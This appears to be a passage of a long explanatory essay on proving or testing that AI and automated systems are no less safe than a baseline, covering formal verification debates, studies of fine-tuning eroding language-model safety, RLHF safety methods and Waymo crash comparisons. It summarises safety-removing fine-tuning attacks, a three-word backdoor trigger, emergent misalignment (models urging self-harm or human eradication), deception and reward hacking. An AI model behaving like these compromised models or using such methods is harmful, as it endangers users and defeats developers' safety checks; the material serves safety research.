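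But the assumptions are strong. The controller must be given the direction in which each control pushes the state and bounds on how hard it pushes. Together, the controls must be able to push the state in every direction. The braking car fails this condition because it has two state variables, position and speed, and only one control. The engine must also be powerful enough to deliver the correction.

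### Which weaknesses a proof removes

A policy that is no worse than a dangerous baseline can be just as dangerous. A proof that the policy meets a fixed specification removes this weakness, but someone has to write every limit that matters into the specification, which the chiller team found hard.

Records from a baseline also contain little about states that it rarely visited. A proof covers every state in the world model, whether or not anyone has data on it, so this weakness moves into the model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

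(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the policy has at least a 99 percent chance of staying safe for 10,000 steps, but if ε is one in 10,000, the guaranteed chance drops to 37 percent. A filter that acts ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in about 17 minutes. Someone also has to estimate ε, which brings back the problem of measuring rare errors from limited data.

The average failure rate can fall while rare disasters become more common. To avoid this, Oh and colleagues require every run to be safe with probability 1. The protection comes from that requirement, and the proof shows only that the policy meets it. Constrained Policy Optimization also has a theorem, but it limits only the average cost. A no-degradation criterion can protect rare situations too, if it applies to each situation separately.

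A proof has a clearer advantage over testing when the system faces adversaries. Suppose a language model gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in a million. Random tests will rarely find such a prompt, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. A proof that covers all inputs covers whichever one the attacker chooses. The proof still depends on the threat model, the part of the world model that lists what an attacker can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

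A proven limit on harm per run does not limit total harm, which can grow with use even if the rate per run never rises. Unless the proven limit is zero, the specification also has to cap harm across the whole deployment, for example by setting a maximum number of accidents of a given severity per year. Skalse and colleagues want specifications to include social limits of this kind. The world model must then cover how many copies of the system are running and how they affect each other.

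### When a no-degradation proof is formal

Whether a requirement is absolute or comparative is a separate matter from whether the evidence is a proof or a test:

| Requirement | Evidence from a proof | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within a fixed limit | A filter that keeps every run safe in the model | 3,000 runs without a failure |
| Be no worse than the baseline | The trust-region bound for one update | A trial that alternates the old and new controllers |

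One example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is partly a comparison with a baseline. An AI system translates a program from one language to another, such as C to Rust, and a verifier proves that the two programs are equivalent. If the C program calculates a wrong drug dose, so does the Rust program. The example also includes an absolute requirement, that the new program be free of certain kinds of security flaw.

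An equivalence proof can be as rigorous as a proof of absolute safety, and it needs fewer assumptions. Two programs that give the same output for every input have the same effects on the world, whatever the world is like, apart from differences in things like speed, so the proof doesn't require a model of the world or a definition of harm.

A policy equivalent to its baseline can't improve on it. A weaker condition allows improvement by requiring only that the new program's output be acceptable on every input where the old program's output is. The new program then fails only where the old one did, so its failure rate is no higher for any mix of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses, although the attacker can still exploit any remaining failures. But this condition requires a definition of an acceptable output. If that definition depends on what happens after the output, the proof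 needs a world model again.

### Can anyone model the open world?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing program, makes the most direct objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people listed the possible dangers and examined them directly. He also considers even small language models, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verification tools.

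A good answer to the objection about size is that the verifier doesn't have to analyse the network. The AI system can submit each solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and a simple program can check the proof before the solution is carried out. The objection about the world model is harder to answer.

Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had proved that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 percent to about 40 percent.

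He also accuses supporters of promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't depend on such a promise, because a specification can include probabilities of harm. That is a fair reading of the proposal, which explicitly allows proven upper limits on the chance of failure. But such a limit is only as reliable as the probabilities in the model.

Nora Ammann, a contributor to the proposal, answers several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, mainly by arguing that a model can be sound without being exact. In the car example, an engineer who doesn't know how wet the road will be can assume that the car slows by between 3 and 5 metres per second every second. The filter must then leave 100 / (2 × 3), or about 17 metres, for stopping. That is more space than the car needs on a drier road, but the guarantee covers every road in that range.

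The two sides disagree most clearly about DNA synthesis. Skalse and colleagues imagine a system that verifies that the risk from a genetic sequence stays below a cautious limit. Dickson replies that predicting the effects of a new virus would require a simulation of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

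Ammann thinks it would be enough to answer a much narrower question, whether any of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect anyone. This rule would also block some useful gene therapies, and it would not cover sequences that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA, a danger Dickson also mentions. One of the proposal's co-authors suggests something simpler in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. Engineers might well be able to prove that, but the board would then have to judge the biology.

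Human behaviour is harder to simplify. Another commenter asked how anyone could produce a sound model of human psychology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. That could work for pedestrians, whose speed is limited. For a persuasive chatbot, the verifier could probably approve almost no replies if the set included everything a reader might do. Ammann agrees that the approach is not promising for chatbots and recommends it for areas where the science is well understood, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

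A formal guarantee holds only if its model is accurate. Because the model may be wrong, supporters of formal guarantees also want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what actually happens. The monitor checks the condition the guarantee depends on, which answers one critic's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. Deciding what to do when the check fails is a harder practical problem, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

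Ammann describes a design with two controllers for this purpose. The verifier only has to prove that for the next couple of steps the system stays where a conservative baseline controller can still rescue it, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. Like SOOPER's cautious policy, the baseline controller doesn't have to do the whole job well. If the model is wrong about the rescue itself, as with the wet road, the baseline controller may fail too.

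Supporters have two more general replies. The first is that an AI system can be truly dangerous only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which means accurate models of the world must be possible. But people may be unable to read an accurate model inside an AI system, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability. The second is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but some methods need more assumptions than others. For example, if the old and new controllers face the same unknown weather, a fair trial can compare them without a model of the weather.

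One of the main funders of this work, the British research agency ARIA, is now moving towards narrower applications. It dropped a planned phase of machine-learning research from its programme because it expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. This choice fits what both Ammann and her critics say about where proofs work best, because engineers can specify software and chips far more completely than they can specify human society.

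### Anthropic's case for doing without

Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* assumes that nobody will understand alignment well enough to make confident predictions before AI systems reach the level of human experts. It proposes that developers train a model and then audit it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the cause, return to an earlier point in training and try again. After release, they keep monitoring the model and repeat the process if necessary.

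The essay acknowledges that this approach "largely gives up on the ability to make highly-confident, principled arguments for safety". It defends the approach mainly on the grounds that competition may not allow the years a proper theory would take. It hypothesises that a fairly small number of attempts will probably produce a model with no remaining warning signs, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned.

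The approach depends heavily on whether the methods fail independently. Six methods that each miss a dangerous model a third of the time would all miss it in only 1 of 729 cases if their failures were independent, but in up to a third of cases if they shared the same blind spot. The essay doesn't estimate these rates, but it recommends that researchers who know all the methods try to build a dangerous model that gets past them.

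Repeated attempts also select for models that pass the tests, whether or not they are safe. How much this matters depends on how often training goes wrong. Suppose the tests pass every safe model and miss 5 percent of dangerous ones. If 20 percent of attempts produce a dangerous model, about 1 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. If 99 percent do, about 83 percent of the models that pass are dangerous. A long series of failed attempts suggests the actual rate is closer to the second case. According to the essay, developers with excellent versions of all the methods might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, but if they have only two or three, even a few repetitions could lead to failure.

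Anthropic gives up on proof but still holds its models to an absolute standard, rather than the no-degradation criterion, and relies on tests to check it. The process ends only when the warning signs are gone, so a model that shows the same warning signs as its predecessor has to go back for more training, even though it is no worse. The essay limits this approach to systems at roughly the level of human experts, because a system that reasons much better than people could find ways past the tests that no human tester would think of.

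## Experiments on whether further training preserves a language model's safety

A developer who relies on tests instead of proofs needs to know how often further training makes a model less safe. Language models provide a lot of evidence on this because developers train them in stages. A company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and then the company or a customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on new examples) to improve it at some task. The safety-trained model is the initial safe policy, and the no-degradation criterion requires the fine-tuned model to be at least as safe.

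### Ordinary fine-tuning in 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers scored 5. They then trained the models for one pass through popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers.

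| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (text and images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models became less safe every time, although nobody had put harmful examples in the data. Training Llama-2 on Alpaca raised the number of answers with the worst score from 1 to 53. Safety consistently fell more on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more harm.

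Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 19.7 percent with 500 of them mixed into Alpaca and 22.1 percent with 1,000, still about four times the original rate.

Deliberate attacks raised the rate of harmful responses far more. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, raised its rate from 1.8 to 88.8 percent. For Llama-2, ten examples and five parameter updates raised it from 0.3 to 50 percent. So a model can lose much of its safety training within a handful of updates, long before small tolerated losses would add up.

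### Narrow training with broad effects

The models that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned became more willing to obey harmful requests. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to innocent questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Betley's group fine-tuned GPT-4o only on computer code with security flaws. In reply to prompts unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

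According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. The second control is more informative because the code was nearly the same and only its apparent purpose changed.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) attributes broad misalignment after fine-tuning to a small set of directions in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that were there before fine-tuning. Removing those directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent. Domingues and colleagues still describe the cause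 as contested, since rival explanations rest on different models, data and training methods. But if this explanation is right, a safety-trained model can pass its tests and still contain a pattern of bad behaviour that a small amount of training brings out. The tests would then measure how safe the model is now, but not how easily the next update could make it unsafe.

The fullest measurements so far come from EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 13 datasets already known or expected to cause the problem, such as bad advice about finance. They then compared each result with its own starting model on up to 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. To avoid counting what the model had been directly taught, they left out items from the same subject area as the training data. They express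 the change as a share of the room that was left for the model to get worse:

shift = (new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

If a model deceives in 60 percent of its answers before training and 77 percent after, the shift is 0.17 / 0.40 = 0.425. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 |
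| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The two newest models changed least, and size made no clear difference. There is only weak evidence that developers have largely fixed the problem. Gemma-4-31B has a low average because seven of its eight behaviours barely moved, but its deception rose a lot. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, possibly because of the training method. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and in 48 of this model's 64 layers it did not alter the part that combines information across the text. At the other end of the table, Ministral-3-14B also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability,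 so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, and other language models did the scoring.

As a control, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers for 12 of the datasets, and those models shifted by close to zero. This suggests that harmless fine-tuning need not make a model less safe. It doesn't contradict the 2023 results, which involved other models, data and measures.

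### Training on answers that a program can check

All of these models learned by imitating example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's own answer, for instance against the correct solution to a maths problem, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, by Cho, Song and colleagues, reports that this training left safety intact. They compared six models trained this way and two trained on example solutions with their starting models, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. On average, the share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points after training with verifiable rewards and rose by almost 25 points after training on example solutions.

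Their results for the individual models are less reassuring. Each rate in this table is an average over the five collections, weighted by their number of prompts. This weighting reproduces the published averages.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checked rewards, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checked rewards, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% |
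| Qwen2.5-7B | Checked rewards, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checked rewards, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Checked rewards, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Checked rewards, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example solutions (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example solutions (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |

All of the improvement comes from two runs that began with a maths model so unsafe that it gave harmful answers to most of the prompts. The rate of harmful answers rose in the other four runs. Some of those increases are small enough to be chance, but the 32-billion-parameter model went from 99 harmful answers to 157 on the largest collection of 1,000 prompts, which is too big a rise to dismiss. With a tolerance of 5 points, all six runs trained with checked rewards would pass a no-degradation test, and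 both runs trained on example solutions would fail. With no tolerance, the model that was safest at the start would fail after either kind of training.

The two kinds of training also improved the models' maths by different amounts. On a set of competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model improved from 13.3 to 16.7 percent with checked rewards, compared with 60.0 and 53.3 percent with example solutions. Part of the difference in safety may be because training with checked rewards changed this model much less. That can't explain all of it, because some of the smaller models improved a lot at maths with checked rewards and their safety changed little.

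Cho and colleagues also prove a condition under which safety cannot change. Their model answers each prompt by following one of several lines of reasoning, and training includes a KL penalty with weight β for departing from the starting model. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each line by

w = exp(success rate / β)

and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The resulting change in the average safety of the answers is

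Cov(safety, w) / E[w]

where both the covariance and the average are under the starting model. If success has nothing to do with safety, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same.

Suppose a model is equally likely to follow a line of reasoning that always succeeds and one that always fails, and both are safe 90 percent of the time. However much training favours the first, 90 percent of answers remain safe. If the successful line is safe only 80 percent of the time and the other is always safe, training with β = 1 lowers the share of safe answers from 90 to about 85 percent. With β = 0.001, the setting for the 32-billion-parameter model, the policy would follow the successful line almost every time and be safe 80 percent of the time. A second theorem bounds the loss of safety when success and safety are related, but in this example the bound is 100 percentage points.

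The condition is plausible for maths, because solving an equation rarely requires a harmful answer. But the proof assumes that the answers to each prompt are optimised separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one subject can change its answers on another, as happened with the insecure code. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem, though they cover only Qwen2.5 models with rewards for maths and code.

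The reward also has to measure what it is meant to. Domingues and colleagues cite research in which models learned to exploit flaws in their reward, on harmless tasks and in a company's real training runs, and became broadly misaligned as a result. Checking answers with a program is therefore not enough to keep a model safe if the model can earn the reward by cheating.

### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

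In the verifiable-rewards results, improvement in one model offset decline in others. Within a single model, safe answers to some prompts can likewise offset unsafe answers to others. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It affects methods that train a second model to score how unsafe each answer is, where zero or less means safe, and then require the average score to be at most zero. If one answer scores −10 and another scores 5, the average is −2.5, which meets the requirement even though the second answer is unsafe.

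A very cautious answer to one prompt can therefore offset a dangerous answer to another. Peng and colleagues started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the limit on average cost did not make the model any safer, because it already met that limit.

Their method, RePO, removes the credit for extra caution. It maximises

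reward − λ × max(0, cost)

along with the usual KL penalty. An answer with a cost of −10 now counts the same as one with a cost of 0, so it can't offset anything. The penalty weight λ grows during training for as long as unsafe answers remain, up to a maximum. In practice, the program sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for a mixture of helpfulness and lower cost.

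Peng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) compared RePO with Safe RLHF and SACPO, two methods that limit the average safety cost. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model judged safe and, on a mostly different set of prompts, the share that GPT-4 judged safe.

| Method | Alpaca-7B, cost model | Alpaca-7B, GPT-4 | Llama3.2-3B, cost model | Llama3.2-3B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.0% | 23.7% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
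| Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| SACPO | 80.7% | 59.5% | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.5, far below the limit, but more than 9 percent of its answers were still unsafe. RePO cut that to about 4 percent and made the model slightly more helpful than it had been at the start. The cost model that produced the first set of scores was also used to train RePO, so GPT-4's ratings are the better check. RePO ranked first in those ratings too, but more than a quarter of its answers were rated unsafe.

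RePO doesn't entirely prevent one prompt from paying for another. Suppose two answers have costs of 6 and 0 before an update, and 2 and 3 afterwards. The total penalty falls from 6λ to 5λ, yet an answer that was safe has become unsafe. Only a total penalty of zero rules this out, and none of these models reached it. To enforce no degradation on every prompt, a developer could instead penalise

max(0, new cost − old cost)

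where each cost is an average over many answers to the same prompt. With only one answer each, ordinary variation between answers would make even an unchanged model seem to get worse on some prompts.

### A pessimistic limit and a held-out test

RePO comes with no statement of how likely the finished model is to be unsafe. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, supply one by applying the Seldonian framework to language models. During training, their method requires

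average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

The multiplier K makes this stricter than the real requirement, to leave a margin. K increases with the confidence the user demands and decreases with the amount of data. The program then returns the finished model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost, computed from separate test prompts, is within the limit. Otherwise the developer can go back to the earlier model.

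Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. They set the permitted chance of returning an unsafe model at 10 percent and measured the failure rate on the smallest. None of the 30 trials returned an unsafe model. By the usual calculation, this result means the failure rate is below 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, barely below the permitted 10 percent. The trials also used overlapping data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects unsafe models.

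The other experiments had similar results but were small. With LLaMA3.2-3B and five increasingly strict limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the strictest two, in one trial each. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated the new method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

The guarantee concerns the average of a learned score, so safety compensation can still occur. Suppose the costs of 4,000 test answers average −5, with a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound at 90 percent confidence is

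−5 + 1.28 × 10 / √4,000 ≈ −4.8

The model passes easily. But if the costs follow a bell curve, about 31 percent of the answers have a cost above zero.

It's also unclear what a cost of zero means. The cost model learns from pairs of answers in which a person has marked the more harmful one, and its training depends only on the difference between the two costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the training objective unchanged, but it would raise an average of −3 to 2, turning a pass into a fail. Safe RLHF fixes the position of zero by also training on labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, but Chittepu and colleagues leave that part out.

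Comparing the model with a baseline avoids this difficulty. If the developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts and tests the difference in cost, any constant added to both cancels. The no-degradation criterion is therefore better defined than the absolute limit when the only available score was learned from comparisons. Neither criterion helps if the cost model gives low costs to harmful answers, because the proof takes the cost model as given. The proof also assumes that people will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test, but users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

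### Known harms and untested ones

These experiments work well for a harm that somebody has described. A researcher can write prompts that invite the harm, run the old and new models on them, and count the harmful answers. A reliable comparison requires enough prompts. In the verifiable-rewards study, the 32-billion-parameter model's harmful answers on controversial topics fell from two to one out of 40, which is almost no evidence either way, whereas the 1,000-prompt collection showed a clear increase.

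A test can miss even a known harm if the harm appears only after a particular phrase. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each ended with the same three nonsense words, mixed with 100 ordinary refusals. The harmfulness rate on the standard instructions was 4.2 percent, not far above the original 1.8 percent, but it rose to 63.3 percent when the three words were added. This attack was deliberate, but Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some remedies for emergent misalignment accidentally produce models that pass the standard tests and misbehave when the context resembles their training.

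Test results are informative about an untested harm only if that harm tends to rise and fall with something that was tested. EMERGE gives a rough idea of how often this is true. The usual measure of emergent misalignment is the share of bad answers to eight general questions. Across the 104 fine-tuned models, that share accounts for 79 percent of the variation in hostility to humans and 77 percent in hallucination, but only 28 percent in deception. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced no bad answers to the eight questions, but discrimination rose, with a shift of 0.18.

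Restoring a model's score on one safety measure doesn't necessarily restore its scores on others. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. They then adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest. Of two versions, the one that scored higher on honesty reached 79.4 percent, above the original model's score, but 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned. Someone who tested only for honesty would have judged it better than the baseline.

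Before 2025, few people would have thought to ask a model fine-tuned on code whether humanity should survive. A developer who keeps the old model can at least compare it with the current one again whenever someone describes a new kind of harm, and find out whether earlier updates made the model worse in that respect.

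## Records of deployed systems judged against a baseline

Fine-tuning experiments compare two models before anyone relies on the new one. For decades, regulators in transport and medicine have approved machines because they seemed no worse than what already existed, and some of those machines have long service records. When such a machine proves unsafe, either the "no worse" rule allowed it or nobody enforced the rule properly.

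### "Overall at least as good" on the railways

European rail engineers call their version of the rule GAMAB, from the French for "overall at least as good". It requires a new system's overall level of risk to be at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. The railway standard EN 50126 includes it as one of several ways to judge whether a risk is acceptable. French law has nearly the same rule, called GAME ("overall at least equivalent"). According to *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), by STRMTG, the state service that oversees the safety of metros and trams, a 2003 decree made GAME compulsory for urban systems, and the current obligation comes from a 2017 decree.

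The word "overall" lets the designer trade one type of risk for another. A driverless metro removes the risk that a driver misses a signal but may add a risk that the doors trap a passenger. GAMAB permits this if the total risk doesn't rise.

Serious rail accidents are too rare to compare accident rates before a line opens, so engineers mostly compare designs. A 2013 EU regulation lets them use a "reference system" as the baseline. EPSF (2023), the French rail safety authority, lists this regulation beside GAME in a guide to safety methods. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and regulators must still be willing to approve it. It must also have similar functions to the new system and run in similar conditions. These requirements cover two of the premises of the no-degradation argument, that the baseline is acceptable and that the conditions of use are comparable.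 They also rule out outdated baselines.

Comparing designs works less well for learned systems. In a document on artificial intelligence, EPSF points out that engineers can check conventional software by making sure its rules are complete and correctly coded. This isn't enough for a learned model, because the result also depends on its parameter values. Two controllers with the same design could therefore differ a lot in safety. France has nevertheless extended GAME to automated road transport, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains how applicants can demonstrate it.

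It is hard to tell how much GAMAB has contributed to the safety of European railways, because they also have detailed technical standards, automatic train protection and inspectors.

### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Driverless cars provide better evidence, because ordinary crashes are common enough to count. The newest peer-reviewed comparison by crash type is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at the robotaxi company Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96 percent below the human benchmark, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent. None of the 11 types showed a statistically significant increase over the benchmark.

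Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Their preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. In the table, a ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate.

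| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate ÷ human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| A vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
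| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 | 0.06–2.81 |

Waymo's software also changed during the study, so one can compare the fleet's crash rates before and after those changes. The rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But with only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, the drop could easily be due to chance.

### How much depends on the human baseline

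Waymo has to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety agency, NHTSA, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of every reported incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of the 372 driverless Waymo crashes, they answered yes for 25 and maybe for 39. They counted both groups to be cautious, which put Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below the human rate. Counting only the 25 would put it 88 percent below. Counting all 372 would put it about 83 percent above, but that would compare a count that includes trivial contacts with human crashes reported to the police.

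The judgements seem reasonable. Across all companies, police were involved in 68 percent of the crashes that the researchers marked as reportable, 42 percent of those marked as maybe reportable, and 16 percent of the rest. But if the definition of a crash can change the result of a no-degradation test from a clear pass to a clear fail, that definition needs to be written down before the test.

Waymo's researchers avoid this problem by counting outcomes that are easier to identify, such as injuries and airbag deployments. They build the human baseline from police records and traffic data for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. They raise the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo publishes updated results on its website, which covered 220.6 million miles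 by March 2026.

The weighting by area has a large effect in one city. This table shows the human rate of injury crashes per million miles in the two studies. The middle column leaves out Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, because Teoh and colleagues made no such correction.

| City | Waymo's baseline | Without the correction | Teoh and colleagues' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.03 | 1.38 | 1.33 |
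| Los Angeles | 2.42 | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.35 | 2.28 | 1.42 |
| San Francisco | 7.25 | 4.93 | 1.27 |

The two baselines nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ almost fourfold in San Francisco. The most likely reason is that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urbanised area, while Waymo's cars drove mainly in the dense centre, where people crash more often per mile. The studies also cover somewhat different periods. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.70, is 86 percent below Waymo's baseline of 4.93 but only 45 percent below Teoh and colleagues' baseline of 1.27. Waymo's baseline is probably fairer for a car that replaces human trips on the same streets, but it relies on a statistical model of how risk varies across the city.

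Critics object that both baselines are too low. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard "way too low" in its report on the IIHS study. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), others say that a comparison with the average car, which may be old or have a distracted driver, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Teoh and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that beating the human average, which includes drunk and aggressive drivers, does not make a driverless fleet "safe".

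Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change today's roads, which is a sensible thing for a regulator interested in total harm to measure. Waymo also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that uses the newest human-driven cars as the baseline. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher bar than the average, requiring the safety principles for self-driving cars to aim for at least the safety of a careful and competent human driver.

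About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Analyzing the wider crash data in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Doyeon Jang (2026) found that someone was injured in 28 percent of driverless crashes and 66 percent of human ones. For driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44 percent, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Having fewer people at risk isn't evidence of better driving, though it does benefit the public, as Teoh and colleagues note, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit.

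### What the miles can say about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. The human drivers in their data were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times, and their rate per mile would produce about 1.1 such crashes over the distance Waymo drove. A fleet with the same rate would have about a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

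In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how many miles it would take to get a firm answer. They started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

- To show with 95 percent confidence that a fleet's death rate is no higher than this takes 275 million miles without a death.
- To measure a death rate of this size to within 20 percent takes about 8.8 billion miles.
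- To have a good chance of showing that a fleet is safer than people, if it is really 20 percent safer, takes about 11 billion miles.

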